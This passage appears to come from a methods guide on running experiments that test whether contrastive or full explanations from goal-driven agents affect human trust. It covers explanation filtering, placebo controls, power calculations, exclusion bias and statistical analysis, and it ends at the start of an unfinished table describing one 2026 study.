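To answer, the software collects three kinds of reason. It takes the goals above the action in the tree, but skips any goal that the agent reaches by choosing an option, since "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee". It takes the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out other options. Finally, for every option that was open but not chosen, it adds a preference for the chosen one. That gives six reasons. If the question is "Why did you get your own staff card instead of a colleague's?", only two remain:

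| Reason | Kept? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | No | Remove goals that are above both fact and foil |
| A staff card was available | No | Remove conditions on plans that are above both |
| Ann was not in her office | No | Remove ruled-out options from choices above the point where fact and foil split |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | Remove preferences from those same choices |
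| I had my own card | Yes | Keep the conditions of the action itself |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Yes | Keep preferences from the choice where fact and foil split |

The fact and foil split at "get a staff card", so anything that concerns the choice between kitchen, office and shop drops out.

The filter also removes the conditions of all earlier actions, which has no effect here because getting the card is the agent's first action. Winikoff, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, argues that people ask about the first action that surprised them and so have no questions about the ones before it. This assumption will sometimes be wrong.

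Even the full explanation leaves out conditions that the agent brought about itself, so an agent buying coffee doesn't give "I was at the shop" as a reason. The 2026 definition also omits failed attempts ("I tried to get pod coffee") and preparations ("I needed to pay in order to get coffee"), which the method in *Why Bad Coffee?* could include. An explanation is therefore full only under a particular set of rules, which researchers should publish.

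Winikoff turned the selected reasons into English by hand, which lets differences back in. It is safer to write one phrase for each reason and use it in both texts:

- Full: "I got my own staff card because I wanted coffee from the kitchen, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee, I had my own card, and I prefer using my own card to using a colleague's."
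- Contrastive: "I got my own staff card because I had my own card, and I prefer using my own card to using a colleague's."

### When nobody names the foil

If a question doesn't state a foil, the software considers every *valid foil*, meaning an action the agent could have taken instead of the fact. The fact and the foil must each be a possible first step of an option at some choice in the tree. Going to the kitchen therefore has no valid foil, because it only continues a plan the agent has already started.

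When a question's foil is implied, the software removes a reason only if the filter would remove it for every valid foil. The answer is therefore the union of E(X/f) over all valid foils f, where E(X/f) is the set of reasons for doing X instead of f.

In the coffee example, this union is no shorter than the full explanation. Getting the card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. If the foil is the shop, fact and foil split at the top of the tree, so the filter removes none of the six reasons and the union contains them all. A researcher who used this scenario without choosing a foil would give the full and contrastive groups the same explanation.

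The shop foil also shows that the filter is imperfect. Ann's absence rules out office coffee, but it is no more a reason to go to the kitchen than to the shop. The rules keep it even though it fails Lewis's test. Researchers should read the output before using it and drop scenarios in which the two explanations barely differ.

### How much shorter contrastive explanations are

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 random trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches below each goal, which made it roughly similar to an existing tree for a pancake robot. For every action in every tree, the software produced the full explanation and a contrastive one for each valid foil, and counted the reasons in each.

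The median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. This makes sense because a full explanation includes reasons from every level above the action and from every earlier action, while a contrastive one leaves out the earlier actions and everything above the point where fact and foil split. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones in two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

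The test counted reasons rather than words and always used one specific foil, so it doesn't show how long the answers are when the foil is implied. It also doesn't show whether anyone benefits from the shorter text. The full explanations in Winikoff's survey had only three to seven reasons, so his participants never saw the long explanations that are shortened the most.

### A different method: searching the log

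Software can also build a contrastive explanation from a record of what the agent did. Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot that ordered beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Their program works in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that led the robot to order beer. That plan applies when the robot is at the fridge and has no beer available.
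2. It looks for plans that include fetching a beer. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used.
3. It lists the conditions that the fetching plan has and the ordering plan lacks. Here the only one is that beer is available in the fridge.
4. It searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false. The robot had deleted its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

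Winikoff's method would reach much the same conclusion, that no beer was available. Ex-Plan adds when and how the robot found this out, which could help someone who suspects a faulty sensor.

But it can't always explain a preference. In the coffee example both cards were available, so no event in the log ruled out the colleague's card. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when several plans are possible, the log must also record why the agent picked one. Their program also needs the user to name the foil.

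The program's answers can also be nearly circular. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a car turns left instead of right, and the answer given is that turning right was ruled out when the belief that right was the chosen route was deleted. The useful reason, heavy traffic, appears earlier in the log. Davies and Esfandiari tried the program on three simulated agents but did not test the explanations on people.

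Either method will do for an experiment, but both explanations should come from the same method. If the full explanation came from a goal-plan tree and the contrastive one from a log, the contrastive group would also learn about the timing of events, and any advantage might come from that extra information.

### What else differs between the two explanations

Even with a shared source, a contrastive explanation differs from a full one in at least four ways besides its focus on the foil.

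The two coffee explanations differ in length, with 47 words in one and 23 in the other. If people trust the agent more after reading the short one, they may simply dislike long lists. Being short can also count against an explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that explanations with only one reason are too short, and four of the six contrastive explanations in the 2026 survey had only one reason.

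A simple control is a full explanation cut to the same length as the contrastive one. For the coffee example, the researcher could give each person in this group two of the six reasons, drawn at random. One of the 15 possible pairs is the contrastive explanation itself, so the researcher should leave it out. If people respond equally well to random pairs, the benefit comes from brevity and not from the choice of reasons.

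A *two-by-two design* goes further by varying length and contrast separately:

| | About 23 words | About 47 words |
|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive** | The two reasons that separate fact from foil | The same two reasons in wordier sentences |
| **Not contrastive** | Two of the other four reasons | All six reasons |

Suppose average trust on a five-point scale is 3.6 for short contrastive texts, 3.1 for long contrastive texts, 3.5 for short non-contrastive texts and 3.0 for long non-contrastive texts. A study with only the usual two groups would compare 3.6 with 3.0 and attribute the whole 0.6 difference to contrast. Comparing all four groups shows that shortness raises trust by 0.5 and contrast by only 0.1. Wordy sentences can be irritating in themselves, so it helps to ask people how clear each text was.

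The contrastive explanation leaves out facts that the full one includes, such as that Ann was out. If those facts affect trust, the difference between the groups reflects what they know about the situation and may have nothing to do with contrast. The researcher can put the omitted facts in the description that everyone reads. The full explanation then adds no information, though the repetition may bore people. Whether to do this depends on what real users would already know.

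**Naming the foil.** An explanation such as "I did this instead of charging the battery" names the foil, an alternative that the reader may not have considered. In Winikoff's survey, two of the six contrastive explanations named the foil, while none of the full ones did. The easiest control is to mention the alternative in the scenario ("The agent could also have borrowed a colleague's card"), so that all groups, including the one without an explanation, think of it.

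An explanation that compares the agent's own card with a colleague's won't help someone who wondered why the agent didn't go to the shop. Winikoff suspects that such a mismatch made people prefer the full explanation in his pancake-flipping scenario, and he recommends letting users name the foil, the alternative they want the agent's choice compared with.

Participants in every condition should choose a foil before seeing any explanation, for example by picking an answer to "What did you expect the agent to do instead?" from a list. If only the contrastive group did this, it would also be the only group to have thought about alternatives. The list needs an option for people who expected what happened, since they have no foil. To measure how much it matters that an explanation addresses the participant's own foil, the researcher can randomly give half of the contrastive group an explanation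 about their own foil and the other half an explanation about a different one.

In the coffee scenario, though, anyone who chose the shop or Ann's office would get all six reasons, so their contrastive explanation would be the same as the full one. Letting readers choose the foil only works if each likely choice leads to a short answer. When that is impractical, the researcher can run a pilot with a couple of dozen people to find the foil most readers have in mind, then use it for everybody.

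### What a group without an explanation controls for

People in the no-explanation group read the same situation and see the same action, so their answers show how people react to the agent's behaviour alone. This comparison is useful because explanations don't reliably raise trust. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveyed user studies and found that only about half of the studies that compared explanations with none, or with random ones, confirmed an increase in trust.

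But the no-explanation group also reads less, spends less time thinking about the agent, and never sees the word "because". It may also answer fewer questions. In Winikoff's survey, people who saw an explanation answered nine questions about it before rating their trust, and the no-explanation group skipped those questions. Any difference between the groups' results could come from these things rather than from the agent's reasons.

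People in the no-explanation group may also already know what the explanation would tell them. In the hand-mixing scenario, everyone read that the robot had no mixer, so people given no explanation already had all the information in the contrastive one. An older experiment by Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had a similar problem. Sixteen people worked with a software agent to find and deliver coloured blocks. In both conditions the agent reported what it saw and did. In the explanation condition it also gave its goal, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block" rather than just "I'm going to Room C1".

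Participants took about as long with explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593 seconds). One reason Harbers and colleagues suggest is that people could usually work out the agent's goals from its actions. A no-explanation group is therefore most informative when readers can't easily guess the reason for an action.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A researcher can add a group that reads an uninformative explanation, to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of getting any explanation at all. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*, after the placebo pills in medical trials.

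The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The table shows how many agreed. The figures for small favours come from a later paper by Eiband and colleagues, and those for large favours come from an article by Silicon Canals.

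| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. People often cite only the first half of this result, and a 2024 blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises how it has entered the literature. The percentages are also rough, because the six groups averaged 20 people each. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) partly replicated the experiment and found that agreement depended on the kind of reason people heard, which suggests that they were listening to it.

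In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain it was.

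Only two people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read empty explanations and all ten who read real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the no-explanation group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

These groups are tiny, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as none against four about 9% of the time. A placebo explanation should also make no claim about the quality of the advice, but one of the empty explanations told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

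Eiband and colleagues concluded from the experiment that researchers should compare real explanations with empty ones, not only with none, and this advice is still sound. If real explanations do better than empty ones, the content matters. If the two do equally well and both beat no explanation, people may be responding to the mere presence of a reason.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a more recent experiment, made its placebos differently. Participants judged the size of a model's errors. One condition had no written explanation, one had an explanation of the case in question, and one had an explanation written for a different case. The swapped explanations match the real ones in style and average length, which is hard to achieve with invented empty sentences.

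| | No written explanation | Real | From another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Real explanations raised confidence (p = .002), and swapped ones may have done so too (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between real and swapped explanations, but this doesn't prove that the two have the same effect.

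Swapping explanations between scenarios wouldn't work for short scenarios about robots, because readers would notice if a drone's explanation for its route mentioned a missing mixer. A better placebo for the hand-mixing scenario is "I mixed by hand because that was the action my program selected", which is true but tells the reader nothing new. Ideally, the study would also have a longer placebo, since one line is a poor match for an explanation with six reasons.

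An empty explanation can itself affect trust, so it can't replace the no-explanation group. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study in which empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. If people recognise a placebo explanation as empty, it may lower their trust, which would make the real explanation look better than it is.

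### A checklist for scenarios

Before collecting any data, a researcher should check each scenario for the following:

- **Every stated reason is true of the situation.** Compare each one with the description, word by word. One full explanation in Winikoff's survey mentions a task to guide a rescuer when the drone's task was to deliver supplies.
- **False beliefs are deliberate.** If the robot acts wrongly because it believes that a working mixer is broken, the explanation should report that belief, and the description should let readers find out that it is false.
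- **Every reason matters.** Ask whether the agent could still have done the same thing, for the same purpose, if the reason had been false. If so, find out why the software included it.
- **The contrastive reasons all appear in the full explanation**, in the same words.
- **The foil was possible**, and people in a pilot thought of it without help.
- **The foil gets equal treatment.** Either every group reads about it or none does.
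- **The shared text is identical in all groups.** In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the groups with explanations read about the robot's "first action" and the group without read about its "next action".
- **The description doesn't give away the answer**, unless real users would already know it.
- **The order of the reasons is fair.** If the decisive reason always comes last in the full explanation, some readers won't get that far. Randomise the order, or vary it between scenarios.
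- **The placebo is true and makes no promises** about how good the agent's decision is.
- **Someone who has never seen the program understands the text.** Ask a few people to explain in their own words what the agent did and what else it could have done.

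## Allocating participants, ordering the questions and analysing the answers

Once the texts are ready, the researcher must decide whether each person reads one kind of explanation or all of them. *Repeated measures*, in which everybody goes through every condition, need far fewer people. Some participants trust most machines and others trust hardly any, and these differences add noise to comparisons between separate groups. If the same person rates the robot under both conditions, the researcher can subtract one rating from the other, which removes the effect of that person's general level of trust.

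A study needs fewer participants if each person rates both conditions. How many fewer depends on the correlation ρ between a person's ratings in the two conditions. Using two separate groups takes 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people in total. With a correlation of 0.5, that means four times as many, for example 350 people instead of 88.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that repeated measures raise problems of order, carryover from one condition to the next, and suspicion about the purpose of the study. All three are serious here. A person who has read the full explanation of the hand-mixing still knows the robot's goals when the contrastive explanation leaves them out. A person who gets an explanation in one scenario and none in the next may think the robot is hiding something. Randomising the order spreads these effects over the conditions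 but doesn't remove them.

A compromise is to give each person all three conditions, but in different scenarios, so that nobody reads two explanations of the same action. Anna might read full explanations in scenarios 1 and 2, contrastive ones in 3 and 4, and none in 5 and 6, while Ben gets the same conditions matched to different scenarios. This works for questions about a single action, but not for a question about the robot as a whole, because Anna's answer will reflect all three conditions.

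Many researchers compare trust across separate groups, each seeing only one version until the side-by-side preference question at the end, as Winikoff did. Participants already know one version by then, so the researcher should report preferences separately for each group. If people mostly prefer the version they already know, familiarity may be the reason.

Software should allocate people in shuffled blocks, for instance blocks of three with one place for each group, so that the groups stay about equal in size. The invitation and consent form shouldn't mention explanations, because people in the no-explanation group will then wonder why they didn't get one.

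### The order of the questions

Questions about people's general trust in technology belong before the first scenario, because reading about the robot could change the answers. Adjusting for these answers also makes the comparison more precise. If an earlier answer correlates with the outcome at *r*, adjusting for it reduces the number of people the study needs by a fraction of roughly *r*². Winikoff found a correlation of 0.52 between general trust in technology and trust in the pancake robot, which would reduce the number by about 27%.

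A question about trust can make people suspicious. Asking background questions before the treatment can change how people react to it, while asking them afterwards can distort the analysis. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) examine this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the background questions a few days earlier, or by putting unrelated questions between them and the treatment.

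Each person should see the scenarios in a random order, because people get tired and one bad decision by the robot can lower their trust in everything it does afterwards. If the bad decision always came fifth, the researcher couldn't tell whether trust in the sixth scenario was low because of that scenario or because of the one before it. In the preference questions, the two explanations should swap sides at random.

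Questions about the quality of an explanation need more care, because only two of the three groups can answer them. Winikoff's survey had nine questions about each explanation, a total of 54 before the last trust rating. Someone asked whether an explanation "seems complete" will start looking for gaps, and may trust the robot less after finding some.

Asking about trust before quality within each scenario doesn't solve this, since the quality questions about one scenario still come before the trust question about the next. It's better to collect every trust rating first, then show one or two of the explanations again and ask about their quality. The drawback is that people judge an explanation on a second reading.

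Another option is to ask the no-explanation group the same number of questions about the description of the situation. That makes the groups equally tired, but criticising a description is different from criticising the robot's reasons. To measure how much the quality questions affect the trust ratings, the researcher can randomly assign half of each explanation group to answer those questions before rating trust and the other half to answer them afterwards.

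### How many people

The sample size depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. Researchers usually express it as a *standardised difference*, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a *d* of 0.5 is 0.4 points. *Power* is the probability of getting a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large, and most researchers aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each of two groups is about:

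*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study with three groups has three pairs to compare, so Holm's correction, explained below, sets a stricter threshold for the smallest *p*-value. The last column is calculated with that threshold.

| Standardised difference | People per group, one comparison | People per group, strictest of three comparisons |
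|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 392 | about 523 |
| 0.3 | about 175 | about 233 |
| 0.5 | about 63 | about 84 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. A study with 35 people per group, about the size of Winikoff's after exclusions, has 80% power only for differences of about 0.67 or more. If the true difference were 0.2, such a study would detect it about 13% of the time.

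Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 35 people per group, an observed difference must be at least about 0.47 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant result will be more than twice the true size, and it may be in the wrong direction.

Testing whether trust is appropriate takes still more people, because the researcher has to compare an explanation's effect on trust after right actions with its effect after wrong ones. If the two effects differ, statisticians call this an *interaction* between the explanation and the system's correctness. Each effect is the difference between two averages, trust with an explanation and trust without one, so the comparison combines the random errors of four averages.

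If an explanation raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations after right actions and not at all after wrong ones, the interaction is 0.5. If each of the four conditions has its own group, detecting that interaction takes about 126 people per group, or 504 in total. Detecting a simple difference of 0.5 between two groups takes 126 people in total. If the explanation also raises trust by 0.25 after wrong actions, the interaction shrinks to 0.25, and the study needs about 2,000 people.

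Showing every participant both right and wrong actions avoids most of this problem. The researcher can then calculate how much more each person trusts the right actions than the wrong ones, and compare this gap between the groups. If a person's ratings of right and wrong actions correlate at 0.5, the gap varies between people about as much as a single rating does, so the table applies again. Each group still gets a different kind of explanation, so no participant reads more than one.

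### How many scenarios

Researchers want to draw conclusions about explanations in general, but they test them on a handful of scenarios. With different scenarios, the results could change even if the participants were the same. Psychologists have known about this problem at least since 1973, when Clark criticised the statistics in language research in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The result of an experiment on memory for words, for example, may depend on which words are on the list. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that ignoring variation between stimuli can seriously distort the results.

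The remedy is to treat the scenarios as a sample too. For two groups that read the same scenarios, a formula from Judd and colleagues gives the uncertainty of the difference between them. Rewritten slightly, it is:

(standard error)² = 4*P*/*n* + 4*E*/(*nk*) + *S*/*k*

Here *n* is the total number of people and *k* the number of scenarios. *P* is the variance in general trust between people, *E* is the variance of the remaining noise in single answers, and *S* is the variance in the explanation's effect between scenarios. Adding people reduces the first two terms but not the last.

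A hypothetical study has 400 people and six scenarios, with *P* and *E* both at 0.5. The explanation raises trust by 0.3 on average, but this effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across scenarios, so *S* is 0.09. In about one scenario in six, the explanation lowers trust.

| | Squared standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 people, 6 scenarios | 0.0208 |
| 800 people, 6 scenarios | 0.0179 |
| 400 people, 12 scenarios | 0.0129 |

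Doubling the number of scenarios raises power much more than doubling the number of people. In this example, power never gets above about 50% with six scenarios, or about 88% with twelve, however many people take part.

A researcher who writes 24 scenarios can give each participant a random eight, since few people want to rate all 24. If the scenarios come in matched right and wrong versions, each participant should see only one version of each.

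A researcher with only six scenarios can test each one separately, as Winikoff did for most questions. The conclusions then apply only to those six. Running six tests also makes a false positive more likely. If no scenario had any real effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 26% of the time.

### Whom to leave out

Online participants sometimes click through a survey without reading it, so researchers add *attention checks*, such as an obviously false statement. It's reasonable to remove people who fail, but the check should come before the software allocates anyone to a group.

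An invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Each group has 50 careful people, who rate their trust at 3, and 50 hurried people, who rate it at 4. The explanation doesn't change anyone's trust, but it makes the survey longer, so more of the hurried people who see it have stopped paying attention by the check at the end.

| | Careful people who pass | Hurried people who pass | Average trust of those who pass |
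|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 40 | 3.44 |
| Full explanation | 50 | 10 | 3.17 |

After the exclusions, the explanation seems to lower trust by 0.28 points. Random allocation had made the groups alike, but the exclusions made them different. Equal pass rates wouldn't prove that the comparison was unbiased, since different kinds of people might fail in each group.

This is *post-treatment bias*. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) found that 46.7% of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had filtered people by, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected.

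They also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can be. More than a thousand people read a short biography of a judge, Allison Eid. Some of the biographies mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered overall support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who thought their own politics were close to hers, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The mention of Trump had made people see Eid as more conservative, so those who read it and felt close to her were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it.

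Researchers who study explanations can easily lose the benefit of random allocation by analysing only the people who say they understood the explanation, or by adjusting for perceived understanding to see whether an explanation affects trust "directly". This is because the explanation can itself affect perceived understanding. Winikoff removed 27 people because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed, and an explanation could affect that as well.

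The safest main analysis includes everyone who entered a group, whether or not they read carefully. This keeps the comparison between groups fair, though it may understate an explanation's effect on attentive readers. The researcher can still report how many people in each group passed a later check.

People who quit halfway are harder to deal with, because their answers are missing. Montgomery and colleagues mention calculating the most extreme results the missing answers could produce. If 95 out of 100 people in a group finish and rate their trust at 3.5 on average, the average for all 100 must lie between 3.38 (if the other five had all answered 1) and 3.58 (if they had all answered 5). Five dropouts hardly matter here, but thirty could change the conclusion.

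### Answers written by AI

Attention checks no longer show that a person is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that uses a language model to complete surveys by itself. The program passed 99.8% of the checks, which included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

That proves such a program can exist, but not that such programs are answering many surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and later papers overstated the danger and mixed up different risks. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, the company through which Winikoff recruited his participants, and another used to advise it. These ties are a reason to look for independent evidence, though they don't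 make the reply wrong.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that concluded this hadn't happened yet. Two of the researchers also work for Prolific. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the study rigorous but thought that organised fraud by humans, sometimes with the help of language models, was the broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports a similar finding by the researcher Litman that apparent bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Bots keep improving, so even a sound estimate of how common they are may soon be out of date.

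If 10% of the answers come from programs or people who ignore the explanation, a real difference between the groups will appear 10% smaller, and the study will need about 23% more participants to detect it. A program that does read the explanation could do more damage. It might rate the longer text higher because that seems the sensible answer, and the researcher would then report the program's rating as a human preference. Random allocation spreads such programs evenly over the groups but doesn't stop them reacting to the text.

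Researchers can use a panel that checks people's identity, and run part of the study in a supervised room to see whether the results match. An open question can help identify pasted text, but *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) studies real participants who use language models to answer such questions, so a pasted answer doesn't prove that a program also gave the ratings. If researchers plan to exclude anyone based on the open question, they have to ask it before allocation, like any other check.

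### Comparing the groups

Trust ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that 4 is higher than 3 but the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. The *Mann-Whitney test* compares two groups using only the order of the answers. Suppose four people in the contrastive group answer 5, 4, 4 and 3, and four in the full group answer 4, 3, 2 and 2. There are 16 possible pairs with one person from each group. The contrastive reader gives the higher rating in 12 pairs and the same rating in 3. Counting ties as half gives 13.5 out of 16, or 84%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With so few people, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time.

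The 84% is worth reporting along with the *p*-value because it measures the size of the difference. It is the same quantity as the AUC in earlier sections, applied here to two groups of people.

For three groups, the *Kruskal-Wallis test* ranks all the answers together and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A significant result means that the groups differ somewhere, but doesn't identify which ones. *Dunn's test* then compares each pair using the same ranks. If there are no ties, it calculates:

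*z* = (difference between the average ranks) / √[*N*(*N* + 1)/12 × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*N* is the total number of people in the three groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups being compared. With 35 people in each group, the denominator is about 7.3, so two average ranks have to differ by about 14 places out of 105 for *z* to reach 1.96.

These tests assume that every answer comes from a different person. If 105 people each rate six scenarios, the researcher can't enter 630 ratings as though 630 people had given them. Averaging each person's ratings solves that problem but hides the variation between scenarios.

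An *ordinal mixed model* handles both. It assumes that each person has an underlying level of trust in each scenario, and that thresholds divide this level into the five possible answers. For each threshold θₖ between two neighbouring answers, the model is:

log-odds(rating is *k* or lower) = θₖ − (effect of the group + person + scenario + effect of the group in that scenario)

The "person" and "scenario" terms account for some people being more trusting and some scenarios being more reassuring. The last term accounts for an explanation helping more in one scenario than in another, which is the variation *S* from the formula above. If the researcher leaves out this last term, the model will treat an effect that depends on these particular scenarios as if it were general. But with only a few scenarios, the estimate of this variation will be rough.

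The results are in log-odds. An effect of 0.4 means that the explanation multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5. As with *d′*, equal rises in percentage points are not equal on this scale. A rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large in log-odds as one from 50% to 60%. Log-odds are hard to interpret at first, so the researcher should report the plain percentages as well.

### Holm's correction

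If three comparisons at the 5% level are independent and no real differences exist, at least one will be significant about 14% of the time. *Holm's correction* keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the last with .05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

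| Comparison | *p*-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and full | .012 | .0167 | Significant |
| Contrastive and none | .030 | .025 | Not significant, so stop here |
| Full and none | .040 | None | Not significant |

The last comparison fails even though .040 is below .05, because the procedure has already stopped. If the middle *p*-value had been .020, all three would have been significant. The simpler *Bonferroni correction* compares every *p*-value with .0167, so only the smallest would have been significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences, so there's little reason to use Bonferroni here.

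A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests the researcher includes in it. A study with three comparisons, six scenarios and four outcomes has 72 possible tests. Correcting for all 72 would make real differences very hard to find, so it makes more sense to choose one main outcome, combine the scenarios in one model and correct for only the three comparisons.

### Claims of no difference

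To claim that two explanations work equally well, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*, not just a non-significant result. The researcher first sets a *margin*, the largest difference too small to matter to a designer. The two explanations count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

With a margin of 0.3 points, two studies might both find a difference of 0.05:

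| | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large study | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Equivalent |
| Small study | 0.25 | −0.36 to 0.46 | Undecided |

Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test. Showing equivalence with 80% power and a margin of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 428 people per group, even if the explanations really are equally good.

### A model plan for three groups

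Because there are so many choices, a researcher who makes them after seeing the data can usually find something significant. *Preregistration* means putting a dated plan on a public website before collecting any answers. The researcher can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which results come from the plan. This one is for a study of whether full or contrastive explanations help people tell a robot's right actions from its wrong ones:

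1. Write 24 stories about the robot, each with a right and a wrong version that differ in one fact. For every version, prepare a full and a contrastive explanation.
2. Ask everyone about their general trust in technology, and include two attention checks and an open question. Remove anyone who fails both checks at this point, and nobody later.
3. Allocate 720 people to the full, contrastive and no-explanation groups, 240 in each. This is slightly more than the 233 that the table gives for a difference of 0.3. The table ignores variation between stories, so simulate the whole study first with estimates from a pilot, and add stories or people if the power is below 80%.
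4. Show each person eight stories in random order, four with right actions and four with wrong ones, and never both versions of the same story.
5. After each story, ask for agreement from 1 to 5 with "I would let the robot handle a situation like this without checking". Then ask whether the robot did the right thing, and whether the person would let it continue or take over.
6. After the last story, ask the two explanation groups about the quality of two explanations. Finish by asking everyone which explanation they prefer for two stories, with the sides randomised.
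7. Analyse everyone in the group to which the software allocated them. Report how many people quit each group, and how far their missing answers could change the result.
8. For the main test, fit an ordinal mixed model to the answers about letting the robot work unchecked. In the statistics program R, this is `clmm(rating ~ group * correct + (1 + correct | person) + (1 + group * correct | story))`. Compare the gap between right and wrong actions in each pair of groups, and apply Holm's correction to the three comparisons. State in advance how to simplify the model if the software can't fit it.
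9. As a check, subtract each person's average rating of wrong actions from their average rating of right ones, and compare these gaps with the Kruskal-Wallis and Dunn's tests. Report both analyses if they disagree.
10. Call two groups equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between their average gaps lies between −0.3 and 0.3 points.
11. Report the shares of right and wrong actions that people let the robot continue, and treat the results on quality and preference as secondary.
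12. Claim an improvement in appropriate trust only if the explanation widens the gap between right and wrong actions.

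## A complete example: the 2026 study of explanations by goal-driven agents

The pancake robot comes from an experiment that Winikoff presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. He compared full, contrastive and no explanations of the same six actions to test whether people prefer contrastive explanations and whether these are more effective. People preferred them in only some of the scenarios, but reported more trust after reading them than after reading full ones. This is his main argument for contrastive explanations. But the trust result could also be read another way, because people who got no explanation trusted the systems almost as much as people who got a contrastive one.

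### Participants and questions

Winikoff recruited fluent English-speaking adults through an online panel, and software allocated them evenly to the three groups. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, from 50 men and 54 women. Most (72) were under 35, and about six in ten had some programming experience, so the participants may have found a robot's list of beliefs and goals easier to follow than most people would.

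All participants first rated 11 statements about their trust in technology and AI. They then read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, the two groups that received explanations answered nine questions about the explanation. Seven made up the satisfaction scale, one was about understanding, and one was about whether the explanation had too little detail, the right amount or too much.

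All three groups then rated "I trust the autonomous system" from 1 to 7 and said whether the system had done what it should (yes, no or unsure). After the third scenario for each system, they also rated six statements about trust from 1 to 5, including that they were wary of the system and that they could count on it to be correct all the time. The main trust results come from these six statements. At the end of the survey, everyone saw the full and the contrastive explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

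Everyone read about the robot before the drone and saw the scenarios in the same order, so differences between early and late scenarios may partly reflect tiredness.

### The six scenarios

These are the six scenarios in Winikoff's survey:

| Scenario | Action | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
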